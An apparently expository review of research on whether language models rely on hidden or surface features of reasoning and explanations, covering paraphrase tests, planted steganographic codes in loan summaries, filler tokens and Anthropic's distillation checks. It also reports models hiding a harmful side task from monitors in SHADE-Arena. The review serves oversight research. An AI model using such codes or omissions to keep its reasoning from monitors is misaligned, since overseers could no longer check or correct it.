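# Measuring how much a model reader relies on features of an explanation that people cannot see

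## What a model reader can take from a text that a person does not see

Language models increasingly read text that other language models wrote. One model writes out its reasoning about a problem, and another model, or the same one a moment later, uses that reasoning to produce an answer. The model can get something different from the text than a person does, although people who supervise such systems also read the text and tend to assume the model gets roughly what they do. A language model's output depends on everything in its input, including the choice between two synonyms, the order of a list and the capitals in a heading. Any of these could change the answer even if a person doesn't notice them. Researchers measure this effect by rewording the text while keeping its meaning, then checking whether the model that reads it does worse.

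*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a language model's explanations help a second model predict its answers. In a medical example, the first model read a short description of a patient, answered whether the patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. The second model then predicted what the first would say about another patient, whose description differed in one or two features, such as age. It predicted twice, once knowing only the original answer and once with the explanation as well. If the explanation puts a lot of weight on age, and the new patient is much older, the second model has reason to expect a different answer. Across 18 explaining models and 7,000 pairs of questions from health, business and ethics, the explanations raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on which model wrote them.

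A person who reads only the explanation may see that age mattered, understand how a predictor could use that, and conclude that the text works the way it appears to. She can't tell from the accuracy figures whether she is right. The explaining model may write longer sentences when its answer is close to flipping, and the second model may have picked up on the length. Comparing predictions with and without the explanation shows that the text helped, but identifying what in the text helped requires repeating the test with the explanation reworded.

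A person's good opinion of a text is also weak evidence that she and a model take the same thing from it. In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) gave one model's reasoning to other models and found that the models' agreement with each other on 100 medical calculation problems rose from 25% to 66%. Fifteen researchers rated some of the same kinds of reasoning for clarity and preferred the kinds that increased agreement between models. But the raters only judged how understandable the reasoning seemed and never had to work out an answer from it, so the study doesn't show whether people and models took the same thing from the text.

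### The terms

In these experiments, an explanation is a text meant to help its reader predict or reconstruct something. Reasoning traces, short rationales and English descriptions of a model's internal state all qualify. *Self-CTRL* (2026) similarly counts an explanation as useful if it helps an outside simulator, human or program, predict how a model will behave on related inputs. The model reader is the language model that receives the explanation and is scored on what it does with it. Surface form covers a text's wording, order, layout and punctuation, as opposed to its meaning.

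A human-invisible feature is a property of the text that changes the model reader's output by carrying information an attentive person would not find in it. Some of these features cannot be detected by eye, such as zero-width characters or a Cyrillic letter that looks like the Latin letter it replaces. Most are visible, but people have no reason to read anything into them.

In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) trained a model to summarise loan applications and, in a separate run, to accept or reject applicants using just the summary. In their artificial data, English applicants always got the loan and Welsh applicants never did, while the financial facts alone predicted the outcome only about 70% of the time. They planted a code in the training summaries by writing headings in capitals for English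 applicants and in lower case for Welsh ones. With this code, the model reading the summaries decided correctly every time. A loan officer checking the same summaries would have seen income, expenses, employment and some odd capitalisation, but not the code.

A rewrite is a new version of the explanation meant to keep its meaning. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, separates two things that can change when somebody edits a text: how much of the string differs, and how many of the original claims stop being true. An ideal rewrite changes a great deal of the string and falsifies nothing. Experimenters have three ways of trying for that:

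- A paraphrase, usually by another language model, restates the text in fresh words.
- A canonical form forces every explanation into one fixed template or vocabulary, so that the writer's choices of form disappear. The heart-disease explanation might become a list of factors, each marked as raising or lowering the risk.
- For a human rewrite, a person reads the explanation and writes down what she understood. A cue she never noticed can then get through only if she happens to copy the phrase that held it, or if it goes along with something she did notice.

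Paraphrasing an explanation preserves more of its nuance than rewriting it to fit a template, but may also preserve the hidden code. The template removes more of the code, along with reasoning that doesn't fit its slots.

### The basic measurement

The test needs three accuracies from the same reader on the same questions. Call them A0 without any explanation, A1 with the original explanation and A2 with the rewrite. Then

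rewriting gap = A1 − A2

share of the benefit lost = (A1 − A2) / (A1 − A0)

Suppose the reader gets 50% of the questions right unaided, 80% with the original explanation and 74% with the rewrite. The rewriting gap is 6 percentage points. The original raised the score by 30 points, so the rewrite lost 6/30, or 20%, of the benefit.

The benefit A1 − A0 is a simple measure of usable information, meaning what this particular reader can get from the text, which may be less than the text contains. Mayne and colleagues divide the benefit by the room left for improvement, 1 − A0, which in the example gives 30/50, or 60%, for the original and 24/50, or 48%, for the rewrite. Their figure measures how good the explanation was. The share of the benefit lost measures more directly how much the reader relied on the wording.

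Measuring the loss as a share of the explanation's benefit is more fragile than measuring it in points, because the benefit is often small. Mayne and colleagues found benefits ranging from 3.8 to 10.8 points of accuracy, so a rewrite that lowered accuracy by 2 points would remove 53% of the smallest benefit but only 19% of the largest. The benefit can also be close to zero, for instance when the reader already does well unaided, or negative when the explanation misleads, as *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) points out. In Pal and colleagues' work, gpt-oss-20b got 45% of the medical calculations right with no reasoning text and 24% when it received the reasoning of a much smaller model, so a share of the benefit would be meaningless. An experiment should therefore report accuracy without the explanation, with the original and with the rewrite, as well as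 the ratio.

Explanations that state the answer cause a different problem. The reader can copy the answer, and any competent rewrite will preserve it, so A1 and A2 will match regardless of what the rest of the text contributes. Pal and colleagues had a separate model remove explicit statements of the answer before passing the reasoning on.

### Three causes of a gap

Information carried by the wording is the cause that motivates the test. In this case, the writer's choice of wording varied with something relevant to the question, the reader's answers depended on that variation, and the rewrite removed it. How much information a text can carry this way depends on how many equally acceptable wordings the writer could choose from, which entropy measures.

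A gap can also come from ordinary sensitivity to phrasing. Models often do better on text in a familiar style, even when neither version hides anything. In the loan experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained another reader on plain summaries and then gave it the summaries with coded headings. The coded summaries were long and full of hedging, while the reader had learned from short bulleted lists. It accepted applicants regardless of their finances and scored 47.8%. When it first restated each summary in its own style, it scored 65.2%. Because this reader had never seen a code in training, the 17-point difference had nothing to do with any message in the headings.

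The remaining cause is content lost in rewriting. Anwar and colleagues used two paraphrasing prompts. In the light one, they asked the paraphraser to keep all details and the structure. In the thorough one, they asked it to break up every possible channel in formatting, word choice and sentence structure. A model judge rated the content intact in 97% of the light paraphrases and 84% of the thorough ones. One damaged summary presented annual expenses of $18,742 as monthly expenses. On 2,000 summaries that contained no code, thorough paraphrasing lowered a reader's accuracy from 69% to 66%. On the applicants the reader should have rejected, accuracy fell from 67% to 59%, apparently because vague phrases had replaced the bad news. Anwar and colleagues attribute this to damaged content alone, but some of it could equally come from the reader's trouble with an unfamiliar style, since the comparison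 does not separate the two.

They ran the rewriting test on six planted codes in all. The reader scored 100% on the original summaries in every case.

| Planted code (English / Welsh applicants) | Where the code sits | Light paraphrase | Thorough paraphrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Headings in capitals / lower case | layout | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered / dashed lists | layout | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" / "job" | wording | 84% | 38% |
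| Active / passive voice | wording | 50% | 52% |
| Neutral summary / sceptical memo with invented risk categories | meaning | 100% | 95% |
| Favourable / unfavourable reading of the same facts | meaning | 100% | 100% |

The top row shows that the cause of a drop in accuracy is hard to identify even when the experimenter planted the code. Thorough paraphrasing lowered the reader's accuracy by 39 points, to 61%. If it had only erased the capitals, a reader that also used the finances should have scored about 70%. The extra loss might come from damaged content or unfamiliar style, or the reader may never have learned to use the finances, since the capitals always determined the answer in training. In the "employment" and "job" row, the reader scored 38%, which is worse than chance and suggests that the new wording still influenced its answers, but in the wrong direction. If a reader without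 the summary would score 50% by guessing, the 62-point drop in this row is 124% of the summary's 50-point benefit.

### Three causes of no gap

The reassuring possibility is that the text hides nothing, and the reader works from what the text says.

A signal can also survive the rewriting. The light paraphraser left the heading code completely intact, as expected, since its prompt asked it to preserve structure. The code in the bottom row of the table is harder to remove. The writer described the same education and job history as a strength for English applicants and as a weakness for Welsh ones, so the code was part of what the summary claimed, and any faithful paraphrase has to keep it. A stronger paraphraser does help with codes in the layout and wording, but *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) notes that a weak model may miss important things, while a strong one, such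 as a copy of the model under suspicion, might collude with that model.

The reader may also not use the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, with and without explanations of how the classifiers worked. Given only a description of the task and the names of the classes, the readers already scored above 70% on several datasets, and explanations changed their predictions very little. For one classifier that sorted biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons, an explanation that associated dentists with teeth and dentistry scored the same on average as one built around professors and scholarship. Poché and colleagues note that this does not prove the explanations went unused. But if a text hardly affects the reader, rewording it will hardly produce a gap, whatever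 the text contains. Measuring A0 helps detect this, since a reader that ignores the explanation will have A1 close to A0.

### Reliance without a code

A model reader can rely on the surface form of a text even if neither the model that wrote it nor anyone who trained the two models set that form up as a signal. For example, if the model that assesses heart disease tends to write "however" in borderline cases, a second model can use that habit. This differs from steganography, the hiding of information in a text so that an observer does not notice it, which suggests that the sender planned to hide something.

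Some evidence suggests that model-written text carries traces like this. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), a model received a secret word and an instruction not to mention it, refer to it or hint at it, and then wrote a story. A guesser, by default the same model, read the story and tried to name the word. The secret leaked into the stories anyway. Some of that leakage may be thematic, and a human reader might catch it.

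That explanation fits the results of *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) less well. In that study, models with a preference for a certain animal paraphrased sentences unrelated to animals, and the paraphrases passed a fidelity check. Models that learned from the paraphrases picked up the preference, which rose by 19.1 percentage points for dolphins and 11.1 for eagles, though the effect for owls was not statistically significant. Learning from many texts differs from reading one explanation, so these figures give little evidence about the size of a rewriting gap. But they show that a paraphraser can leave traces of its own in the text it was supposed to clean.

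Training a writer and a reader together could produce the same kind of reliance more systematically. Denamganaï points out that a pair trained only so that the reader can reconstruct the writer's input can develop private conventions that work only between the two of them. That goal does not reward plain English for its own sake. He looked for such conventions in one publicly released pair and did not find them.

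## Paraphrasing a model's reasoning before it answers

An early version of the rewriting test used one model as both writer and reader. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) had a language model reason through multiple-choice questions, replaced the start of its reasoning with a paraphrase, and let it continue to an answer. Accuracy barely changed, so they concluded that the exact wording was unlikely to explain why reasoning helped. Their model predates large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, in which developers reward a model for reaching right answers after thinking at length. Models trained this way, or on the output of such models, do somewhat worse when someone paraphrases their reasoning. This is apparently because the paraphrase makes them less cautious, and there is no evidence so far that it removes a code hidden in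 the wording.

### The 2023 experiment

The model had 175 billion parameters and was fine-tuned with human feedback to be a helpful assistant. It answered questions from eight benchmarks. For each question, Lanham and colleagues sampled 100 pieces of reasoning, averaging four sentences each. They then asked the model for the single most likely answer and recorded the probability it gave to each option.

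For the paraphrase test, the researchers took the first sentence of the reasoning, then the first two, and so on, and told a language model to convey exactly the same information in different words. The paraphraser never saw the question, so it had no incentive to steer the text towards a correct answer. They put the paraphrased opening back into the prompt, and the original model wrote the rest of the reasoning before answering. They had the model write the rest because the last sentences almost always state the answer, and the model would have repeated it if they had paraphrased the whole text.

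Lanham and colleagues plot accuracy for each task but do not give the values. Accuracy stays close to its level with the original reasoning for almost all tasks, at almost every length of paraphrase.

Lanham and colleagues also checked how often the model gave the same answer as it had with its original reasoning. Agreement mostly rose smoothly as the paraphrase covered more of the reasoning, which fits a model that picks up its earlier progress from the paraphrase. If the text contained a code, paraphrasing only the first part would corrupt it and the model would have to start again, so agreement would stay flat or fall as the paraphrase got longer. On algebra and logic questions with six sentences of reasoning, agreement rose less at first. Lanham and colleagues don't rule out some encoded reasoning there, but accuracy on those questions also held up.

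### Whether the model used its reasoning

Unchanged accuracy means little if the model had settled on an answer before it read the reasoning. To check for this, Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short and asked for an answer immediately. In a separate test, they had another model insert a mistake into one sentence and let the original model continue from there.

In one algebra question, 30% of a population own a television, 24% of those own at least four, and the task is to find the share of the whole population that own at least four. The model had correctly worked out 7.2%. When the inserted mistake changed the 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. On that question, it was clearly following the written reasoning.

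The last two columns below give the approximate share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where Lanham and colleagues cut the text or inserted the mistake.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Benefit (points) | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 15.3 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
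| MMLU (exam subjects) | 68% | 71% | 3.8 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | −4.7 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 4.4 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 82% | 84% | 2.7 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 88% | 90% | 2.3 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Most of the evidence against a role for wording comes from the algebra questions, because reasoning added 15 points there and at most 4.4 anywhere else. On ARC Easy, even if the entire benefit had come from the wording, paraphrasing would have lowered the score by less than one point, which is hard to see on a chart that runs from 40% to 100%.

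On LogiQA, cutting the reasoning changed about a quarter of the answers, but reasoning raised accuracy by only one point because it corrected only slightly more answers than it spoiled. A paraphrase could also change many answers in both directions without changing accuracy, so the check on whether individual answers stayed the same is more useful in such cases.

On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning more often changed the answer of a 13-billion-parameter model than that of the 175-billion-parameter one. As models get better at answering without reasoning, a paraphrase test on the same questions has a smaller effect to detect.

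### What unchanged accuracy leaves open

After the paraphrase ended, the model wrote the rest of the reasoning in its own words, so it could have restored anything the paraphrase had removed. When the paraphrase covered the whole text, that text usually contained the answer. At least one of these weaknesses affects nearly every point on the accuracy curves.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* describes a related way for hidden reasoning to survive paraphrasing. A model could reason in a hidden code for many steps and then state the result in plain language. Paraphrasing the text once afterwards would destroy the coded steps but keep the result, so accuracy wouldn't fall. There is little room for this in four sentences, but more in longer reasoning.

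The paraphrases were also fairly light, judging by the example that Lanham and colleagues print. The sentence "Light waves are electromagnetic, while sound waves are not" lost only its comma, and the facts stayed in much the same order. A code based on the order of the facts could therefore have survived. In the loan experiment by Anwar and colleagues, the coded headings did survive light paraphrasing. Lanham and colleagues did not test whether their paraphraser would remove a planted code.

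Lanham and colleagues' result makes it unlikely that wording was a major source of the accuracy gain for this model on the algebra questions. It is much weaker evidence that the wording carried no information at all. They say that they had no independent way to see how the model really reasoned, and that they may have missed other explanations.

The test is also less reliable when people use it to judge single pieces of reasoning. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) compared the test's verdicts with labels of whether each piece was faithful, meaning that it reflected how the model reached its answer. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect, paraphrasing scored between 4 and 26 for four models on logic questions, and between 22 and 30 on a second dataset. The scores are low partly because the test is meant to detect a code in the wording, and reasoning can be unfaithful without one.

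### Filler text

Reasoning could also help simply because it gives the model more text to process before it answers. Lanham and colleagues tested this by replacing the reasoning with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest reasoning they had sampled for the question. Accuracy didn't rise on any task and fell slightly on some. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reported that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did not benefit from such filler either, but warned against assuming the same of larger models.

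That warning was justified. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* found that filler such as a row of numbers raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51% on competition maths problems answered without reasoning. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 recent models on arithmetic and on counting variables in code, and many improved with filler, by up to 13 points. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), Kimi K2.5 wrote its own filler when told not to reason in words. On the 71% of attempts where it complied, counting to 25 raised its accuracy on systems of equations from 28.7% to 45.8%.

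Small models can benefit too. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12.4 points, mostly for smaller open models, on MMLU and ARC, two of the benchmarks from the 2023 study.

Filler doesn't always help. *Think Fast* (2026) tested counting sequences of up to 1,000 tokens, the small units of text that models process, and found no effect when it pooled results across benchmarks. Pooling may hide gains on particular tasks, since Baherwani and colleagues found that every kind of filler they tried made Qwen3-235B better at counting variables, but none made it better at multi-step arithmetic. It is also unclear whether extra computation explains the gains, because in one of their multiplication tests, filler still helped when they stopped it from drawing on the question.

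These results make the paraphrase test harder to interpret. A paraphrase of about the same length would preserve any benefit from length, so the reader may be using more than the meaning even when there is no rewriting gap. A much shorter paraphrase could lower accuracy without removing any hidden information.

The choice of filler can also greatly affect accuracy. Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-397B multiplication problems with ten worked examples. Fibonacci numbers as filler raised accuracy by 1.5 points, while lists of animals, fruits or colours lowered it from about 90% to nearly zero, as the model stopped using the short answer format and wrote at length. The same list appeared before every answer, so it couldn't carry information about any particular question, yet swapping one list for another would still change accuracy by a large amount.

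### The same test on reasoning models

Models trained to reason may depend more on the reasoning they write than general-purpose models do. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) scored how necessary individual reasoning steps were to the answers of 16 models. Two smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 91% and 93% on maths, but 40% and 36% on judging whether a text was positive or negative. General-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, scored below 18%, so paraphrasing their reasoning should change few of their answers.

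In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) report the closest repetition of the 2023 test. They tested nine open-weight reasoning models on questions that every model had answered correctly (600 in maths, 231 in science and 326 in logic). They stopped each model's reasoning 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through, had Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct paraphrase everything up to that point, and sampled eight continuations. A model passed a question if at least five of the eight reached the right answer. In other runs, they inserted errors, random characters or irrelevant text.

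The models nearly always recovered, but paraphrasing caused the most consistent drop in accuracy. It did the most harm in maths, while irrelevant text and random characters did more harm in science and logic. Von Recum and colleagues plot the pass rates but don't give the exact figures. The comparison isn't quite even, because the paraphrase changed all the text so far and the other edits changed only the latest step.

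They attribute the drop to the paraphrases expressing less doubt. In ordinary reasoning, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt about what came before, with phrases like "wait" or "let me check", compared with 6.8% in the paraphrases. When the models continued from a paraphrase, they picked up its more confident tone, and only 7.6% of their sentences expressed such doubt. When the paraphrase covered only the first tenth of the text, four out of five models also shortened their reasoning by about 60%.

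A small follow-up partly supports this explanation. When von Recum and colleagues added "Wait" after a paraphrase of the first tenth, the pass rate on logic questions rose by 3 points. It also helped after every other kind of edit at that point, so it didn't specifically undo the effect of paraphrasing. Lost content may also account for some of the drop, since GPT-5.1 judged most but not all of the paraphrases equivalent to the originals: 93% in maths, 98% in science and 92% in logic.

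So the model is relying on wording here, though probably not on hidden information. A person can see the word "wait" but wouldn't expect the answer to depend on it. Lanham and colleagues mentioned in a footnote that a thoughtful style might prompt a model to imitate a thoughtful writer, but they set the idea aside because earlier work had found evidence against it. The idea now looks more plausible for reasoning models.

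A model might also behave differently because it notices that someone has changed its reasoning. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, warned four open reasoning models that this might have happened. The models did little better than chance at telling whether the first half of their reasoning was a paraphrase. When asked to find a single paraphrased step, they succeeded in a few per cent of cases. But von Recum and colleagues could identify paraphrased reasoning from their models' internal activity with up to 99.6% accuracy. The two studies used different models, but together they suggest that a paraphrase can affect a model's processing even if the model can't report it.

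None of this shows that the test would catch a code if there were one. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, ran a positive control. They trained OLMo-3-7B-Think on reasoning in which a fixed codebook replaced the numbers and key terms, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase what it wrote. If p1 is the probability of the model's original answer after its own reasoning, and p2 the probability of that answer after the paraphrase, their score is

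(log p2 − log p1) / −(log p1 + log p2)

A score of zero means paraphrasing made no difference, and the score approaches −1 as the answer's probability after paraphrasing falls to zero. When the model is nearly certain of its answer, small changes in probability change the score a lot. A fall from 99% to 98% scores −0.34, about the same as a fall from 90% to 80%.

The test detected the planted code on all three tasks, but the signal was clearest early in training and weakened later, most visibly on the task of finding the largest island in a grid. A paraphrase test could therefore detect a code at one stage of training and miss it at another. Liu and colleagues also had trouble teaching the code without reducing accuracy, which may explain some of the odd results.

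All of these repetitions used open-weight models. Napa and colleagues had to leave out the leading proprietary ones, whose interfaces don't let outsiders insert reasoning. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 differently, by comparing models trained on the original reasoning with models trained on paraphrased reasoning.

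## Training a model on paraphrased reasoning

A model that has to continue from a paraphrase of its own reasoning may do worse simply because it would not have written that text. In Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (2025), Fabien Roger avoided this problem by training models on paraphrased reasoning and letting them write their own reasoning, or "scratchpad", at test time. Models trained on paraphrases solved maths problems almost as well as models trained on the originals, and Anthropic has since reported similar results for two newer models. This makes it unlikely that the models' success at maths depends heavily on a code that paraphrasing would destroy. It is weaker evidence about codes that would survive paraphrasing, and about tasks other than maths.

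### Why a paraphrase at test time can mislead

The most direct test would be to stop the model after each paragraph, have another model paraphrase that paragraph, and let the first model continue from the new version. This would remove any code in the wording before the model could use it. Roger tried something like this on a small scale and found that the procedure itself seemed to distract the model. Just asking it to divide its reasoning into tagged blocks, without any paraphrasing, lowered its accuracy by 7% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. If paraphrasing had then brought the total loss to 10%, most of it would have come from the tags.

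The damage can also build up. After reading a paragraph in the paraphraser's style, the model will probably imitate that style in the next one, which the paraphraser then rewrites. After many rounds, the text may have got worse for ordinary reasons, and it would be hard to tell this apart from the loss of a code. Roger made this point when a commenter urged him to run the full version. He also saw no clean place to split the text, since an equation can take up a line of its own.

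He suggested two ways to make such a test fairer. An experimenter could first train the model on its own reasoning, cut into tagged blocks but not paraphrased, so that the tags would be familiar even if the paraphraser's wording was not. The experimenter could instead paraphrase a random number of the opening blocks in the training text. That would make the wording familiar too, but the model might learn a paraphrased version of the code.

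### The experiment step by step

1. Roger took 10,000 pieces of mathematical reasoning from an early checkpoint of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a copy saved partway through training. All of them had reached the right answer.
2. He had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase each one in full. The instructions asked for a standardised style and common formatting. He also left some randomness in the paraphraser's choice of words, so that it wouldn't always replace a phrase in the same way.
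3. He discarded the original and the paraphrase whenever their lengths differed by 25% or more, which happened in roughly 10% of cases.
4. He fine-tuned one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model on the originals and another copy on the paraphrases. A base model has learned to predict text but has not yet gone through reinforcement learning, so it shouldn't already know a code that emerged during that stage. Both copies also learned to give the final answer.
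5. Each of these students then solved MATH problems on its own, writing its reasoning from beginning to end in the style it had learned.

The last step uses no paraphraser, so neither student encounters unfamiliar text. Here, the basic measurement's A1 is the accuracy of the student trained on originals, A2 is the accuracy of the student trained on paraphrases, and A0 is the accuracy of a third student trained to answer without reasoning.

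Suppose the original model had learned to write a numbered list when a quantity was positive and a bulleted list when it was negative, and to refer back to the list's format several steps later. A student trained on the original reasoning could pick up this habit. If the paraphraser turned every list into bullets, a student trained on the paraphrases could not learn it, and should get more problems wrong if the habit was helping.

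### The results

Anthropic's post shows the accuracies in charts without printing the values. In the discussion afterwards, Roger put five times the main gap at about 7 percentage points, so the gap is about 1.4 points. He also tried four weaker base models, labelled XL, L, M and S, and several cruder ways of damaging the text.

| What the student learned from | Base model | Accuracy on MATH |
| --- | --- | --- |
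| Whole-text paraphrases | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 1.4 points below originals |
| Chunk-by-chunk paraphrases | several | slightly below originals |
| Originals or whole-text paraphrases | XL, L, M and S | much lower than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but similar to each other |
| Reasoning with 5% of words removed | L | slightly lower |
| Reasoning with 20% of words removed | L | much lower |
| Counting from 1 to 3,000 | L | poor, no better than answering directly |
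| No reasoning | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | more than 50 points below reasoning |

The last row matters most for interpreting the others. Reasoning added over 50 points here, compared with 15 on the algebra questions in the 2023 experiment by Lanham and colleagues. Paraphrasing could therefore have removed a large gain, but it removed very little of it.

The sample size was 1,500. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n problems is

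√(p(1 − p) / n)

At 80% accuracy and n = 1,500, this comes to about 1 point, the figure Roger gave when a commenter asked. The two students worked on the same problems, which makes the comparison between them more precise. With different problems, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.4 points, as large as the gap. If the students disagreed on, say, 10% of the shared problems, it would be about 0.8 points, and the gap could still be due to chance.

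### Why paraphrasing in chunks did slightly worse

In the chunk-by-chunk version, Roger split each piece of reasoning into several parts and had the paraphraser paraphrase each part separately, using a slightly different prompt. Students trained on these paraphrases scored slightly lower. According to Anthropic's post, the drop was larger for small models, but Roger said in the discussion that this wording probably came from earlier results.

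The loss is small enough that a commenter wondered whether it was meaningful. Roger thought it was, and he expected the difference to persist in a much larger test because the chunked version did worse with several base models on the same questions.

An innocent explanation for the loss is that the chunked paraphrases were less consistent in style. A student that sees the same calculation laid out in several ways has more to learn from the same number of examples. Some of the text was also odd. For example, one chunked paraphrase includes "This doesn't help with X", although the problem has no X. The length filter doesn't explain the loss, because Roger had not applied it to the chunked paraphrases and said that a like-for-like comparison would make them look slightly worse still.

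The commenter also offered a more worrying explanation. A paraphraser that sees the whole text may change the style in a consistent way, for example by swapping numbered and bulleted lists throughout. The code would survive, since the student can learn the new pattern as easily as the old one. Paraphrasing in chunks is less consistent and would scramble more of the code. If this explanation is right, whole-text paraphrasing did little harm because it removed little of the code, and the slightly larger loss with chunks is the first sign that a code exists.

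Roger agreed that swapping the two kinds of list would achieve nothing. But using bullets every time would erase the pattern, and so would choosing between the two at random. Judging by the examples, he thought the paraphraser had done a fair amount of both. He conceded that nobody knew how much of the link between form and meaning had survived, and offered a rough limit instead. If the accuracy a code contributes is E, and paraphrasing removes a share r of it, then the gap is G = rE, and

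E = G / r

He would have been very surprised if the paraphrases had broken less than 20% of the link. If they broke 20% (r = 0.2) and G is 1.4 points, E is 7 points, or at most 14% of a benefit of more than 50 points. He said a gap of 5 points on a future model would worry him a great deal. By the same formula, a gap that size would allow a code worth 25 points, half of a 50-point benefit.

The estimate is rough. The 20% figure is a judgement from reading examples, and sampling error alone could hide a true gap of 3 points, which would raise the limit to 15 points. The formula also assumes that accuracy falls in proportion to the share of the code that is lost. But a code that repeats its message several times could lose a fifth of its signals and still work perfectly. The gap and the estimate would then both be zero, however much the model depended on the code. Roger pointed out that a small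 amount of visible reasoning might account for most of the benefit, in which case the contributions of the visible and hidden parts can't simply be added together.

Differences between the two versions of the paraphrase are hard to interpret because the prompt, the filtering and the amount of text the paraphraser saw all changed at once. Inconsistent style seems the most likely cause, but the experiment doesn't rule out that paraphrasing partly broke a hidden code in the reasoning.

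### How Anthropic has used the test since

Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model, which reports how the company tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, repeats Roger's procedure under the heading "Ruling out encoded content in extended thinking", as does the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
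| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pieces of reasoning | 10,000 | 11,000 | 9,000 |
| Paraphraser | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Test problems | MATH | AIME 2025 | internal maths benchmark |
| Sampling | n = 1,500 | 16 attempts per question | 16 attempts per question |
| Reported result | "very close" | "very similar" | "very similar" |

For both newer models, Anthropic took the reasoning from an earlier checkpoint because the test was expensive. It argues that the final models would give similar results, since a code would probably emerge gradually and most of the reinforcement learning was already done by then. This is reasonable, but it assumes that nothing unusual happened in the last part of training.

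Both cards plot the results with 95% confidence intervals and give no accuracies in the text. The AIME 2025 competition has only 30 questions, so the Opus 4.6 comparison includes 480 attempts per student. At 80% accuracy, each student's standard error could be as high as 1.8 points, and the 95% interval for the difference between students could extend about 5 points either way. The comparison would probably not detect a gap of the size found in 2025, and it might not detect some gaps of the size that Roger said would worry him.

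Anthropic concludes from the similar scores that most of the information Opus 4.6 uses from its reasoning on maths tasks is likely human-understandable. But the test suggests only that whatever Sonnet 4's paraphrases removed wasn't needed. A person might still not understand what the paraphrases kept, since some of the codes in the loan experiment by Anwar and colleagues survived even thorough paraphrasing.

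A model can also keep information from a monitor without using a code, by leaving it out of its reasoning. Anthropic tests this with SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks in which it tells a model to carry out a harmful side task without arousing suspicion. Claude Opus 4.5 revealed the side task in its reasoning in 74% of cases, and Opus 4.6 did so in 26%. The distillation test, named for the practice of training a model on another model's output, would not detect such omissions. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic says that the model probably doesn't use a code but warns that it may still omit things a monitor would need to know.

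### What could cause a false alarm

A false alarm here means that a gap appears between the students even though the original reasoning contained no code. This could happen even after training if the paraphraser writes in a style that is rare in the base model's earlier training text, because 10,000 examples may not be enough for the student to master it. Roger asked for common formatting to reduce this risk.

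Paraphrases can also lose or distort content. In one printed example, the problem is to find the cosecant of 330 degrees. The original model correctly gets −2, then writes "Actually, hang on" before checking its work. The paraphraser changes this to "This is wrong", which is false. The student trained on such text picked up the phrase. On the same problem, it correctly worked out the sine and cosine of the angle, wrote "This is wrong", and started again.

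A student that learns to reject correct results should waste effort and sometimes reach a worse answer. But the main gap was only about 1.4 points, so this can't have done much harm overall. The paraphrases did keep the habit of stopping to recheck, which may partly explain why the gap was so small. Those used by von Recum and colleagues, in contrast, expressed less doubt than the originals.

Distorted content and unfamiliar style both widen the gap, so they could help explain a large gap but not the small one Anthropic found.

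### What could cause a false all-clear

The more serious objections to these results are reasons the two students could score the same even if the original model used a code. One is that the student trained on the original reasoning never learned the code. Suppose the original model reached 90% with the help of a code, but both students reached 80% because 10,000 examples were too few to teach it. The code would then go undetected. Comparing the student trained on the original reasoning with the original model would help, because a student that matches the original model has either learned the code or doesn't need it.

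Roger counted the results from the four weaker base models as further support for his conclusion. This support is weaker than it appears because those students were much less accurate and were the most likely to have missed a subtle pattern. Removing words at random could have provided better evidence. If the student trained on originals relied on a fragile code, missing words should hurt its performance more than they hurt the performance of the student trained on paraphrases. Anthropic reports this comparison only for base model L, where it found no significant difference, and calls the evidence ambiguous.

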